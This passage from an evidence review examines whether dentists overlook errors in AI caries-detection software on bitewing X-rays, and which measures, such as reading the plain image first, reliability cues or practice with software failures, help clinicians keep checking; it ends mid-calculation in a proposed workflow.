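A finding from medicine carries over to dentistry when the conditions that produced it are also present there, not simply because both settings involve clinicians and X-rays. In the flight simulator, people missed the machine's failures when it performed consistently and other work competed for their attention. A dentist who uses software that performs consistently between patients on a busy morning should therefore be more likely to miss its errors than one who sets aside a quiet hour just to read bitewings.

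This rule predicts the direction of an effect better than its size, because a feature can be present to different degrees. Using it also requires knowing which features produced the original result, and most experiments varied only one or two of them.

### Searching for faint signs

Dentists reading bitewings and radiologists reading mammograms both search a series of grey images for faint signs of disease, and in both cases the software marks the image itself. These similarities are a reason to expect findings from mammography to apply to bitewings. The eye-tracking studies are consistent with this. With AI, radiologists looked at less of the breast, and the Berlin dentists looked less often at healthy teeth.

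Decay is more common than breast cancer, so dentists should be less prone to the rare-target effect. *The Additional Information of Bitewing Radiographs* reports on 14-year-olds in a population with little decay. In 73 of them, two examiners agreed on 28 lesions that had reached the dentine, among 1,435 tooth surfaces (2%). Eleven of the 73 (about one in seven) had at least one such lesion, whereas doctors diagnosed cancer in about one in 126 women in the AI group of the Swedish screening trial.

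Decay that the software has missed is much rarer. If 2% of surfaces have decay, software with Overjet's measured sensitivity and specificity would leave it on only about one in 210 of the surfaces it doesn't mark, compared with one in 39 in the earlier example. Rarity should therefore be most troublesome in practices with healthy patients. Experiments can't easily show this because they use so much disease. Decay was present on 56 of 223 surfaces (25%) in *Machine learning algorithms enhance the accuracy of radiographic diagnosis of dental caries*, and on 152 of 369 (41%) in a study from Amsterdam by Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*. (Both counted decay in the enamel, which the 2% leaves out.)

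### Time pressure

Hurrying makes dentists overlook decay. In *Impact of Time Pressure on Dentists' Diagnostic Performance* (2019), 40 dentists read six bitewings under time pressure and six without it, in random order. Their median sensitivity was 50% under pressure and 80% without it, while median specificity was 100% in both conditions. A single consultant provided the correct answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

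These dentists had no software, so the study can't show whether hurried dentists rely on it more. The pathologists described earlier relied on the AI slightly more when rushed, but did not make harmful switches more often. A dentist who would otherwise overlook half of the decay also has more to gain from the software's correct marks, so even if time pressure increases reliance, patients could still be better off with the software.

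### Examining the tooth and watching it over time

Looking at the tooth itself should help a dentist catch the software's errors, but it is of limited help when the decay is between teeth. In *In Vivo Comparison of Laser Fluorescence, Near-Infrared Transillumination, and Conventional Methods*, three examiners who inspected teeth by eye classed 97% to 99% of the lesions as enamel decay and fewer than 3% as dentine decay, and their findings differed strongly from the reference standard. A dentist who glances in the mouth might well miss the decay in the unmarked premolar.

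Shining near-infrared light through the tooth provides further evidence, although its results also differed from the reference standard in the same study. Three-dimensional X-rays might settle some doubtful cases, but *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* advises against using them routinely for decay.

A dentist who doubts the software's mark can also leave the tooth alone and compare the current bitewing with the next one. This offers less protection when the software misses decay, because dentists can't monitor a lesion that nobody has recorded. The next bitewing gives them another chance to find it, but the software may miss it again.

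Feedback is similarly uneven. A dentist who drills into a marked tooth can see whether it was decayed, though if it was sound, the drilling has already harmed it. Dentists get no comparable feedback on unmarked teeth. They may therefore learn to distrust false marks without learning how much decay the software misses. This is conjecture, since none of the dental studies measured what dentists learn from their mistakes.

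### Working without a second reader

In the Swedish trial's standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, whereas a dentist often reads a bitewing alone. If two dentists each missed 30% of decay and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 9%. A dentist working alone has no second reader, so over-reliance could be more dangerous in solo practice. No study described here compares the effects of over-reliance in solo and group practices.

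Solo dentists may also be less likely to have the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Standard of Care in Dentistry* (Perry, Zoukhri and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 35% of US dentists use AI tools, and that use is higher in group practices and among dentists early in their careers. Having a colleague nearby helps only if they read the X-ray without the software's marks, because otherwise the same missing mark can mislead both of them.

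### What each kind of error costs

An overlooked lesion is often less serious in dentistry than in cancer screening. In the Amsterdam study, the three dental radiologists who judged the X-rays also chose a treatment for each surface. Of the 152 decayed surfaces, they would have monitored 104, restored 41 and done nothing about seven. They chose monitoring for 91% of the enamel lesions but restoration for two-thirds of those in the outer dentine. Most of the lesions therefore did not yet need a filling, and a dentist who missed one of these would usually lose only the chance to monitor it.

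Drilling is irreversible, so commission errors are relatively more serious in dentistry. But a false mark does this damage only if the dentist drills. In a practice that monitors early lesions, a false mark on the enamel might lead only to some worry for the patient and another look at the next visit. The same software could therefore mislead dentists equally often in two practices but do much more harm in the one that drills early.

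### Payment per treatment

Some dentists recommend unnecessary treatment even without software. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020), a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. Dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more empty appointments, were more likely to do so. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference.

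A dentist who has spare time and is paid per filling has a reason to accept a false mark, and also to search the unmarked teeth. Payment per treatment might therefore increase commission errors and reduce omission errors. Both predictions are conjecture, because the experiment involved no AI and did not compare ways of paying dentists.

### Marks that the patient can see

Suppliers promote the marks partly as a way to explain treatment to patients. In *Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, Kosan, Krois and colleagues (2022) asked 140 patients in Berlin to imagine that their dentist had found advanced decay. The patients saw the lesion marked with an arrow and then also with the AI's coloured overlay. The overlay made the decay easier to see but did not significantly change their trust in the dentist's decision or their understanding of the need for treatment. The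 imagined dentist agreed with the AI, so the study doesn't show what happens when a patient can see a mark that the dentist thinks is wrong.

*Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care* (Slashcheva, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a non-profit group in Minnesota that had introduced Overjet's software. Of 25 patients who saw the software's marks on their own X-rays, 92% planned to follow the recommended treatment. This is weak evidence about the effect of the marks, because the study had no comparison group and the staff who had recommended the treatment guided patients through the questionnaire. Only 28% of the group's dentists thought the software made patients more likely to accept treatment. The supplier nevertheless added a dashboard that reported treatment acceptance, which can rise whether or not the treatment is needed.

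The display could still influence the dentist. A dentist who rejects a mark the patient has already seen has to explain why, and the online workers described earlier rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more effort. Fear of being sued may have a similar effect. Perry and colleagues describe a mock-jury experiment in which 2,000 US adults blamed clinicians less for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care. Clinicians who rejected the AI's advice got no such protection, even when their own judgment was correct. It is unknown whether any of this leads dentists to accept more wrong marks.

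### When dentists disagree about decay

All of this assumes someone can tell when the software is wrong. Lyell's group knew which medicines were dangerous, and a biopsy can confirm a cancer, but dentists can often reasonably disagree about what a bitewing X-ray shows.

The largest study of this disagreement comes from Pearl, a company that makes dental AI. Dentistry Today's *Artificial Intelligence Beats Dentists in Tooth Decay Diagnoses* reports that Pearl commissioned and published the study. Three dentists read 8,767 X-rays, according to Pearl's *Landmark Study Pits AI Against Human For Dental Diagnosis* (2020). All three saw decay in 370 of them (4.2%), and all three saw none in 79%, so they disagreed on roughly 17%.

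The 4.2% is low partly because most of the X-rays showed no decay. A fairer measure uses only the X-rays in which at least one dentist saw decay, about 21% of the total. All three dentists agreed on about a fifth of these, which is still poor. Even this may overstate their agreement, because two dentists who marked different teeth on the same X-ray counted as agreeing.

Group Dentistry Now's *Human vs. Computer*, a longer, sponsored article, gives a larger total of 10,617 X-rays. One dentist found decay in 15.9% of them, another in 8.6% and the third in 5.3%. The first and third agreed on decay in 5.2%, so the first found decay in almost every X-ray where the third did. They seem to have differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before calling something decay. Pearl also claims that its AI was more accurate than the dentists, but it measured accuracy by agreement with one or two of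 the same three dentists, which can't show who was right.

*Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs*, a 2024 study by Tichý, Kunt and colleagues at a university in Prague, found similar disagreement among five experts who marked decay on the same 100 bitewings. The experts marked between 241 and 425 lesions each, and some pairs disagreed on more than 200. One expert marked far more than the others, but even without that expert, each pair disagreed on between 76 and 148 lesions. Training may help dentists agree. In *The Detection of Dental Pathologies on Periapical Radiographs* (Meusburger, Wülk and colleagues, 2023), 14 dentists tested after a workshop agreed fairly well on decay, with an average kappa of 0.70 in one round and 0.66 in another. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

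A few errors by an expert panel can badly distort the software's apparent accuracy. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tooth surfaces have decay and the software classifies every surface correctly. If the panel overlooks 10% of the decay and wrongly sees decay on 5% of the healthy surfaces, it will call 1,350 surfaces decayed (900 correctly and 450 wrongly). The software will have marked only 900 of those, so its sensitivity will appear to be 67% instead of 100%.

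The same problem affects studies of dentists. If the panel misjudges a tooth, a dentist who correctly accepts a mark or correctly reports no lesion may be counted as wrong. Opening the tooth or examining slices of an extracted one can show whether a lesion is there, but researchers can't do this to thousands of patients. They can restrict planted errors to surfaces where independent experts agree, although these will tend to be the easier cases.

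### What happened when Amsterdam readers used AI

The Amsterdam study tests more directly whether the findings on omission errors carry over. Eighteen people read the 25 bitewings without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with marks from dentalXrai Pro. The software rarely marked healthy surfaces but missed nearly half of the decay.

| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
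|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year dental students (6) | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| General dentists (6) | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Dental radiologists (6) | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| Software alone | | 55% | | 99% |

With AI, the average general dentist found about 12 fewer of the 152 lesions and raised about 11 fewer false alarms. The software did not mark about 68 of the lesions. Since a correct mark is unlikely to make a dentist overlook decay, the 12 or so extra misses were probably among these 68. If so, dentists' detection of unmarked lesions fell by about 18 percentage points (12 out of 68), or more if the marks helped them find some of the marked ones.

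Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that the marks anchored readers' judgments and led them to trust unmarked surfaces. Readers were also more confident with AI, even when they were wrong. But each group had only six people, the session with AI always came second, and the results don't separate marked from unmarked lesions. On a measure that also counted how accurately readers judged the depth of decay, students improved significantly, while dentists and radiologists did not change significantly. The panel may also have been wrong about some of the "lesions" that dentists stopped reporting.

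### How well each claim transfers

The evidence on whether novices are more affected differs by the kind of error. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants. Inexperienced radiologists also followed wrong mammogram ratings more often. But in the Amsterdam study, it was the dentists and radiologists whose sensitivity fell, as it did among the most experienced dentists in Pul's trial.

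The closest dental evidence on skills concerns learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education* describes a Danish trial by Schropp and colleagues (2023) in which 74 students looked for enamel decay, some with AI and some without. When all the students later worked without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly. One session with AI is too short to show whether dentists lose skills over years of use.

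In the table, "well supported" means controlled experiments in medicine show the effect, the features that produce it are present in dentistry, and at least one dental study supports it. "Plausible" means the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "unknown" means the evidence could support either conclusion. The grades apply to whether the effect occurs in dentistry, not to how large it is.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence from medicine | Evidence from dentistry |
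|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks mislead | Well supported | Wrong output caused extra errors in prescribing and diagnosis | Students followed a wrong mark on one tooth |
| Unmarked lesions are missed more often than without software | Plausible | Strong in prescribing, mixed in imaging | Sensitivity fell for experienced readers in two studies, but neither separated unmarked lesions |
| Novices are more affected | Plausible for wrong marks, unknown for unmarked lesions | Novices followed wrong advice more often | Experienced readers lost more sensitivity |
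| Skills fade | Unknown | Colonoscopy studies disagree | No long-term study of dentists |
| Patients are harmed overall | Unknown | Uncorrected ECG errors led to wrong treatment, but AI-supported breast screening found more cancers | No study followed patients to compare harm with benefit |

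## Trials of ways to keep clinicians checking

A useful intervention has to make clinicians catch more of the software's errors without making them reject much more of its correct output. Few trials report both outcomes, and fewer still record how much clinicians checked. One popular approach, showing clinicians an explanation of the software's output, made no clear difference in Jabbour's trial.

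### Judging the case before seeing the AI

If a dentist reads the plain bitewing and records any decay before the software shows its marks, the marks can't influence that first search. The dentist will also notice if the software hasn't marked decay they already recorded on a premolar. Researchers call this delay a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

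*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three forcing functions on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In some rounds, the advice appeared at once with an explanation. In others, a forcing function withheld the advice until participants had made their own decision, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button.

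| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people without AI did much better still on those meals. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed. The likely reason is that people also made less use of correct advice. Working backwards from the table, they found the right ingredient for about 72% of the meals with correct advice when it appeared at once, and for about 67% with a forcing function. (These two figures are rough, because the published percentages are adjusted averages.)

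The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Among people who said they enjoy hard thinking, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make such designs hard to introduce in a clinic.

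*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. A majority vote of at least ten other radiologists determined the correct answers.

| | AI shown at once | Own judgement first |
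|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was correct | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists tend to agree. Judging first raised accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was correct. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong about more than a third of findings, but this AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and this measure of accuracy treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad. A clinic that cares much more about one of them could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

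Radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's seldom changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the ones that conflicted with the AI. The AI was more accurate than either group of radiologists, so they probably should have revised many more. Judging first seems to have protected them from bad advice partly by making them ignore the AI's advice in general.

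Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's findings took no longer on average, which surprised the researchers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference. The order made little difference for critical findings, those that need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, 67% of the radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the flag at once, and 65% if they judged first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The order may matter less for critical findings because radiologists already think harder for themselves when an animal's life is at stake.

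### AI first or physician first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders, AI first and physician first, among 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A version of GPT-4 with custom instructions analysed each case independently, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

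The second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The group that saw the AI first averaged 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

This result is weaker evidence against judging first than it looks. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians mostly scored better by agreeing with it. The trial could not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Also, no group revised its answers without AI, so part of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from a second look at the case.

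A side benefit of having physicians judge first is that it records what they thought unaided. Everett's group could therefore compare physicians' scores before and after they saw the AI's analysis. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Cases took modestly longer when the physician went first, an average of 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI did, but the difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds, and became statistically significant, when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. These were written cases that take about ten minutes each, so the results are weak evidence of how much time reading a bitewing twice would add.

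### How a first judgement can mislead

A clinician who commits to an answer may then defend it. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied this in 28 pathology experts, using the tumour-cell task described earlier. When the AI's estimate was similar to an expert's own wrong estimate, the expert tended to follow the AI more closely and feel more confident. Part of this closeness would occur without any influence from the AI, since an expert who already agrees with it can keep the same estimate. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen the pattern, but it weakened it.

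The same paper describes a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. In two-thirds of all the errors, the AI confirmed a physician's wrong judgement, and almost none of these physicians changed their minds. They had made these mistakes before they saw the AI's output, so the AI did harm only if they would otherwise have reconsidered.

A physician's first judgement can also influence the AI. In Everett's trial, the physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system. The AI was then meant to produce an independent list of diagnoses, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI's agreement with a physician who went first was therefore partly a repetition of that physician's own answers, not fully independent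 confirmation.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used 61 published cases to simulate how a clinician's assessment affects the diagnoses that language models list. They tested eight models, some with several settings, for a total of 21 versions. When the clinician's assessment left out the true diagnosis, the models were less likely to list it, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's assessment made the models 20.4 points more likely to list the true diagnosis, partly because they repeated what the expert had written.

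When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models regained the accuracy they had lost. A simpler precaution is for clinicians to record their first judgement where the AI can't read it. This isn't necessary with software that analyses only the X-ray, because it doesn't receive the dentist's judgement.

Showing advice early may also help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions made physicians more accurate if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they arrived later. That fits the veterinary radiologists, who almost never revised their answers. The best order may therefore depend on whether a clinic has more to lose from following wrong advice or from ignoring correct advice.

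### Cues to how reliable the AI is

Clinicians can't work out which outputs to doubt from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A cue attached to each output could help them spend the same checking time on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

The main test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with some training in AI to two groups. Everyone assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

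One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues when they opened the AI panel: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating of the recommendation for that particular case, shown as a number and a traffic light. Assessors then scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The group that saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

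Only half of the recommendations were wrong, so if the cues helped only with those, the gain on each would be about 15 points. In Qazi's first trial, physicians given flawed recommendations scored 14 points lower across all six cases than those given sound ones, so the cues may have made up for about half of the damage. This comparison is loose because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval also runs from a trivial benefit to one that would make up for nearly all of the damage.

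The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw a red light may have gone back to the patient's details and found the error, as the researchers hoped. Or they may have just rejected whatever was marked red, in which case they checked no more than before and had only shifted their reliance from one machine to another.

This might not matter if the light were always right, but it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that physicians catch 40% of wrong recommendations without a light, 70% when the light is red and 25% when it is green, because green reassures them. If the light turns red for 80% of the wrong recommendations, physicians will catch 61% of them (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 25). If it turns red for fewer than a third, they will catch fewer than with no light. Red lights on correct recommendations would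 also do some harm.

Planted errors probably make the light look more reliable than it would be with natural ones. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for other models to share them. An error that a language model makes by itself may come from a gap or a mistake in material that other models also learned from, and they could then rate it as sound. To test this, researchers would have to use the AI's natural errors and measure separately how physicians perform when the light is wrong.

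The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the stated accuracy helped. An accuracy figure from a standard test could even do harm if it is much higher than the accuracy in the clinic. The cues probably take up little of physicians' time, since a light takes a second to read, but somebody has to run three more models on every case and find out how often they are wrong.

### Practice with a machine that fails

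People who have seen a machine fail may watch it more closely than people who have only heard that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this on 24 people who ran a simulated process while doing several other tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

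Participants who had seen the aid miss faults went on to monitor the alarms more closely and make fewer omission errors than the others. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors. They seem to have learned that this machine misses faults, but not that machines can be wrong in other ways.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published a companion experiment in the same year, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Experiencing these failures made participants check the diagnoses more, but they still did not check everything they needed to. Together, the two experiments suggest that training has to include each kind of error. A dentist who had practised only on bitewings with false marks would have no special reason to search for unmarked decay.

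These experiments are useful because they measured checking directly, which most of the trials with clinicians did not. But they were small, did not involve clinicians or patients, and did not show how long the effect lasts. Three early errors made no meaningful difference in Beck's experiment, so a few failures may not be enough to keep people checking.

Airport security can repeat the experience indefinitely. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon wasn't there. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners prompt feedback, and lets managers count how many weapons each person misses.

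In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept volunteers willing to report faint targets during the stretches in between, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The practice mainly changed how much evidence people wanted before they reported something. It can therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms, which in dentistry could mean more drilling.

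The volunteers had no software to rely on, so the experiment doesn't show that inserted images make people check software more. Wolfe's group later inserted test mammograms into the everyday work of a breast screening service, which shows that a clinic can do it, but they did so to measure the rare-target effect rather than to reduce it. Inserted images take time to read, and the clinic must make sure that no test result ends up in a real patient's record.

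### Instructions, accountability and general training

*Check the box!* summarises two older flight-simulator experiments. In one, people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the other, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to check the system did better than a control group.

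This seems to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Both can be right if instructions reduce automation bias without eliminating it. Telling clinicians to check everything may mostly make them check more of what the software has already pointed out, which is what Lyell's students tended to check.

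Telling people they are accountable is easy, but it means little unless someone later checks their decisions against the correct answers. It also matters what they are accountable for, because a clinic that records only how many patients a dentist sees gives the dentist a reason to check less. In Beck's experiment, paying a bonus to the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. None of these experiments tested clinicians, and online workers who judge ten tables for a small fee have less at stake than a dentist with patients.

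General courses on AI have weaker support, and the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial still did worse with flawed advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with a chatbot in a web application. According to the paper, evidence about automation bias and other risks of AI at this stage of training is still limited.

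A course takes hours of clinicians' time, so it needs better evidence than an on-screen warning does. The failure experiments suggest giving clinicians practice on real errors made by the software they use. A trial could give one group that practice and another group a general course of the same length, then plant errors of both kinds.

### A second human reader

Having a second person to catch what the first one missed didn't work in the flight simulator. *Check the box!* reports that crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, perhaps because each member assumed that another had checked.

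Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied a different arrangement, in which a radiologist reviewed a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They randomly varied the source of the first reading and whether the reviewer knew it. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

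Reviewers were more willing to overrule the AI than a human reader. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI, mainly because reviewers removed false marks. Reviewers also corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%), and telling them takes little extra work. These results are good evidence that clinicians don't always defer to machines.

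Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and reviewers didn't remove enough of them. They removed 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps, which look more like cancer. As with the older mammography software, people found it hardest to reject the errors that looked most plausible.

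Review helped even less with missed cancers. Across AI and radiologist readings combined, the first reader missed a cancer 52 times, and the reviewer found it 20 times. But reviewers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked. The net gain was 7 out of 368 opportunities to find a cancer, or about 2 percentage points.

| First reading | Total | Reviewer got it right | Reviewer got it wrong |
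|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Cancer correctly marked | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Healthy, correctly left unmarked | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The reviewers saw the first reader's marks from the start, so this was not the independent second reading used in many screening programmes. A reviewer who starts without those marks might find more of the missed cancers, but the study didn't test that. Either kind of second reading roughly doubles the reading time and adds more ongoing work than any other measure here.

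### What jurors think of checking

Clinicians might check more if the law rewarded it. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2026 by asking 282 people to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a radiologist. About 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it both before and after seeing the AI's output. If about half of the people judged each version, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

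Reading a scan twice might therefore offer some legal protection, although more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who did. A hospital's lawyers could find this more persuasive than the evidence on accuracy, which is so far quite weak. However, the experiment measured jurors' opinions, not whether the prospect of a lawsuit makes radiologists read scans twice.

Liability can also push clinicians to agree with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes other mock trials by Bernstein's group in which a radiologist missed something the AI had flagged. 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when it was a brain bleed, and 78.7% did when it was a lung cancer. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when they learned how often the AI is wrong.

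The radiologist was wrong in both cases. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false flag will rarely end up in court, because the patient comes to no harm. But nobody knows at the time which flags are false, so following up all of them may be the safest course legally. Bernstein worries that this will lead to unnecessary scans and tests. In dentistry, the equivalent might be a filling in a sound tooth, for which the patient could also sue.

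In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would give clinicians and jurors some of the error rates they now lack. Protection from liability could make clinicians more willing to reject an AI flag they think is wrong, but it could also remove one of their reasons to check. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

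### The measures ranked

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they help people catch a machine's errors. Trials with clinicians and planted errors count most, and studies without any software count little. "Not tested" in the last column means no study described here followed real patients to see whether the measure helped them.

| Measure | People in the main tests | Effect on checking | Effect on accuracy | Effect on patients |
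|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues to reliability | 72 physicians | Unknown, as they may have followed the light | 7.6 points higher when half of the advice was wrong | Not tested |
| Judging before seeing the AI | 199 members of the public, 19 veterinary radiologists, 70 physicians | Adds one unaided reading | Less agreement with wrong advice, but no overall gain over seeing the AI first | Not tested |
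| Telling a second reader who read first | 4 radiologists | Not measured directly | More errors corrected | Not tested |
| Practice with failures | Two small groups, not clinicians | Closer checking of the function that had failed | Fewer omission errors after practice with misses, no fewer commission errors | Not tested |
| Accountability and instructions to verify | Flight-simulator participants | Unclear | Less automation bias | Not tested |
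| Inserted test images | Volunteers without software | Not tested with software | Fewer rare targets missed, probably with more false alarms | Not tested |
| General AI training | 44 physicians, all of them trained | Unknown | Unknown, but trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice | Not tested |
| Legal incentives | 282 mock jurors, no clinicians | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

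## A dental workflow that keeps checking possible and measurable

Dental regulators have begun to issue advice on AI, but they have little evidence to base it on. *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (September 2025), published by RCDSO, the dental regulator in Ontario, Canada, acknowledges that there are no established best practices. A 2025 evidence review by the GDC, the UK dental regulator, found significant gaps in the evidence on best practice and a shortage of large trials.

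Other bodies have adopted broad principles. The US Academy of General Dentistry holds that AI should never replace the dentist in clinical decisions (*Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, 2024). The American Association of Orthodontists wants the orthodontist to be the "human-in-command", according to Orthodontic Products. These principles settle who is responsible, but a dentist can formally remain in command while accepting every AI mark without looking.

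The workflow in the table is therefore a proposal. Trials have tested some of its steps, mostly outside dentistry, but no study described here has tested the whole workflow.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the plain image | Searching only where the software has marked | Borrowed from trials with physicians, veterinary radiologists and the public |
| 2. Record the findings | Dropping a correct finding without noticing | Reasoned |
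| 3. Reveal the AI's marks | Overlooking decay that the software can see | Tested in dentists, with mixed results |
| 4. Resolve each disagreement | Accepting or dismissing a mark without evidence | Reasoned |
| 5. Decide on treatment | Drilling because of a mark | Reasoned |
| 6. Show the patient | Giving in to a mark that the patient has already seen | Reasoned |

### One patient's bitewings

The dentist opens the bitewing that has a false outline on a sound upper molar and no mark on a decayed lower premolar. With the marks switched off, the dentist checks the tooth surfaces in order and notices a faint shadow on the premolar. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues also had all the Berlin dentists start with the plain image, so dentists can evidently work this way. But the researchers didn't compare this order with showing the marks immediately.

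The dentist then calls out the findings to the dental nurse, who enters each as "decay" or "doubtful". The nurse enters the premolar as doubtful. Without that entry, the dentist could easily forget the shadow once the software failed to mark it, and nobody would know. People may defend a first judgement once they have committed to it, but "doubtful" should be easier to revise than a firm yes or no.

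Next, the dentist switches the marks on. This step justifies buying the software, and dentists in the Berlin and ADEPT trials found more decay with AI, though those in Amsterdam found less. Here the marks differ from the dentist's reading on two teeth. The molar has an outline the dentist didn't expect, and the premolar has none.

To check the molar, the dentist hides the outline, looks at the surface again, examines the tooth and opens the patient's previous bitewing. If the dark band was there two years ago and hasn't changed, the dentist has little reason to drill now.

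For the premolar, the dentist has to decide how much a missing mark should count. Suppose the shadow seemed to have a 50% chance of being decay. Overjet's software left 23.4% of decayed surfaces unmarked and 99.1% of healthy ones, so the chance falls to

0.234 / (0.234 + 0.991) = 19%

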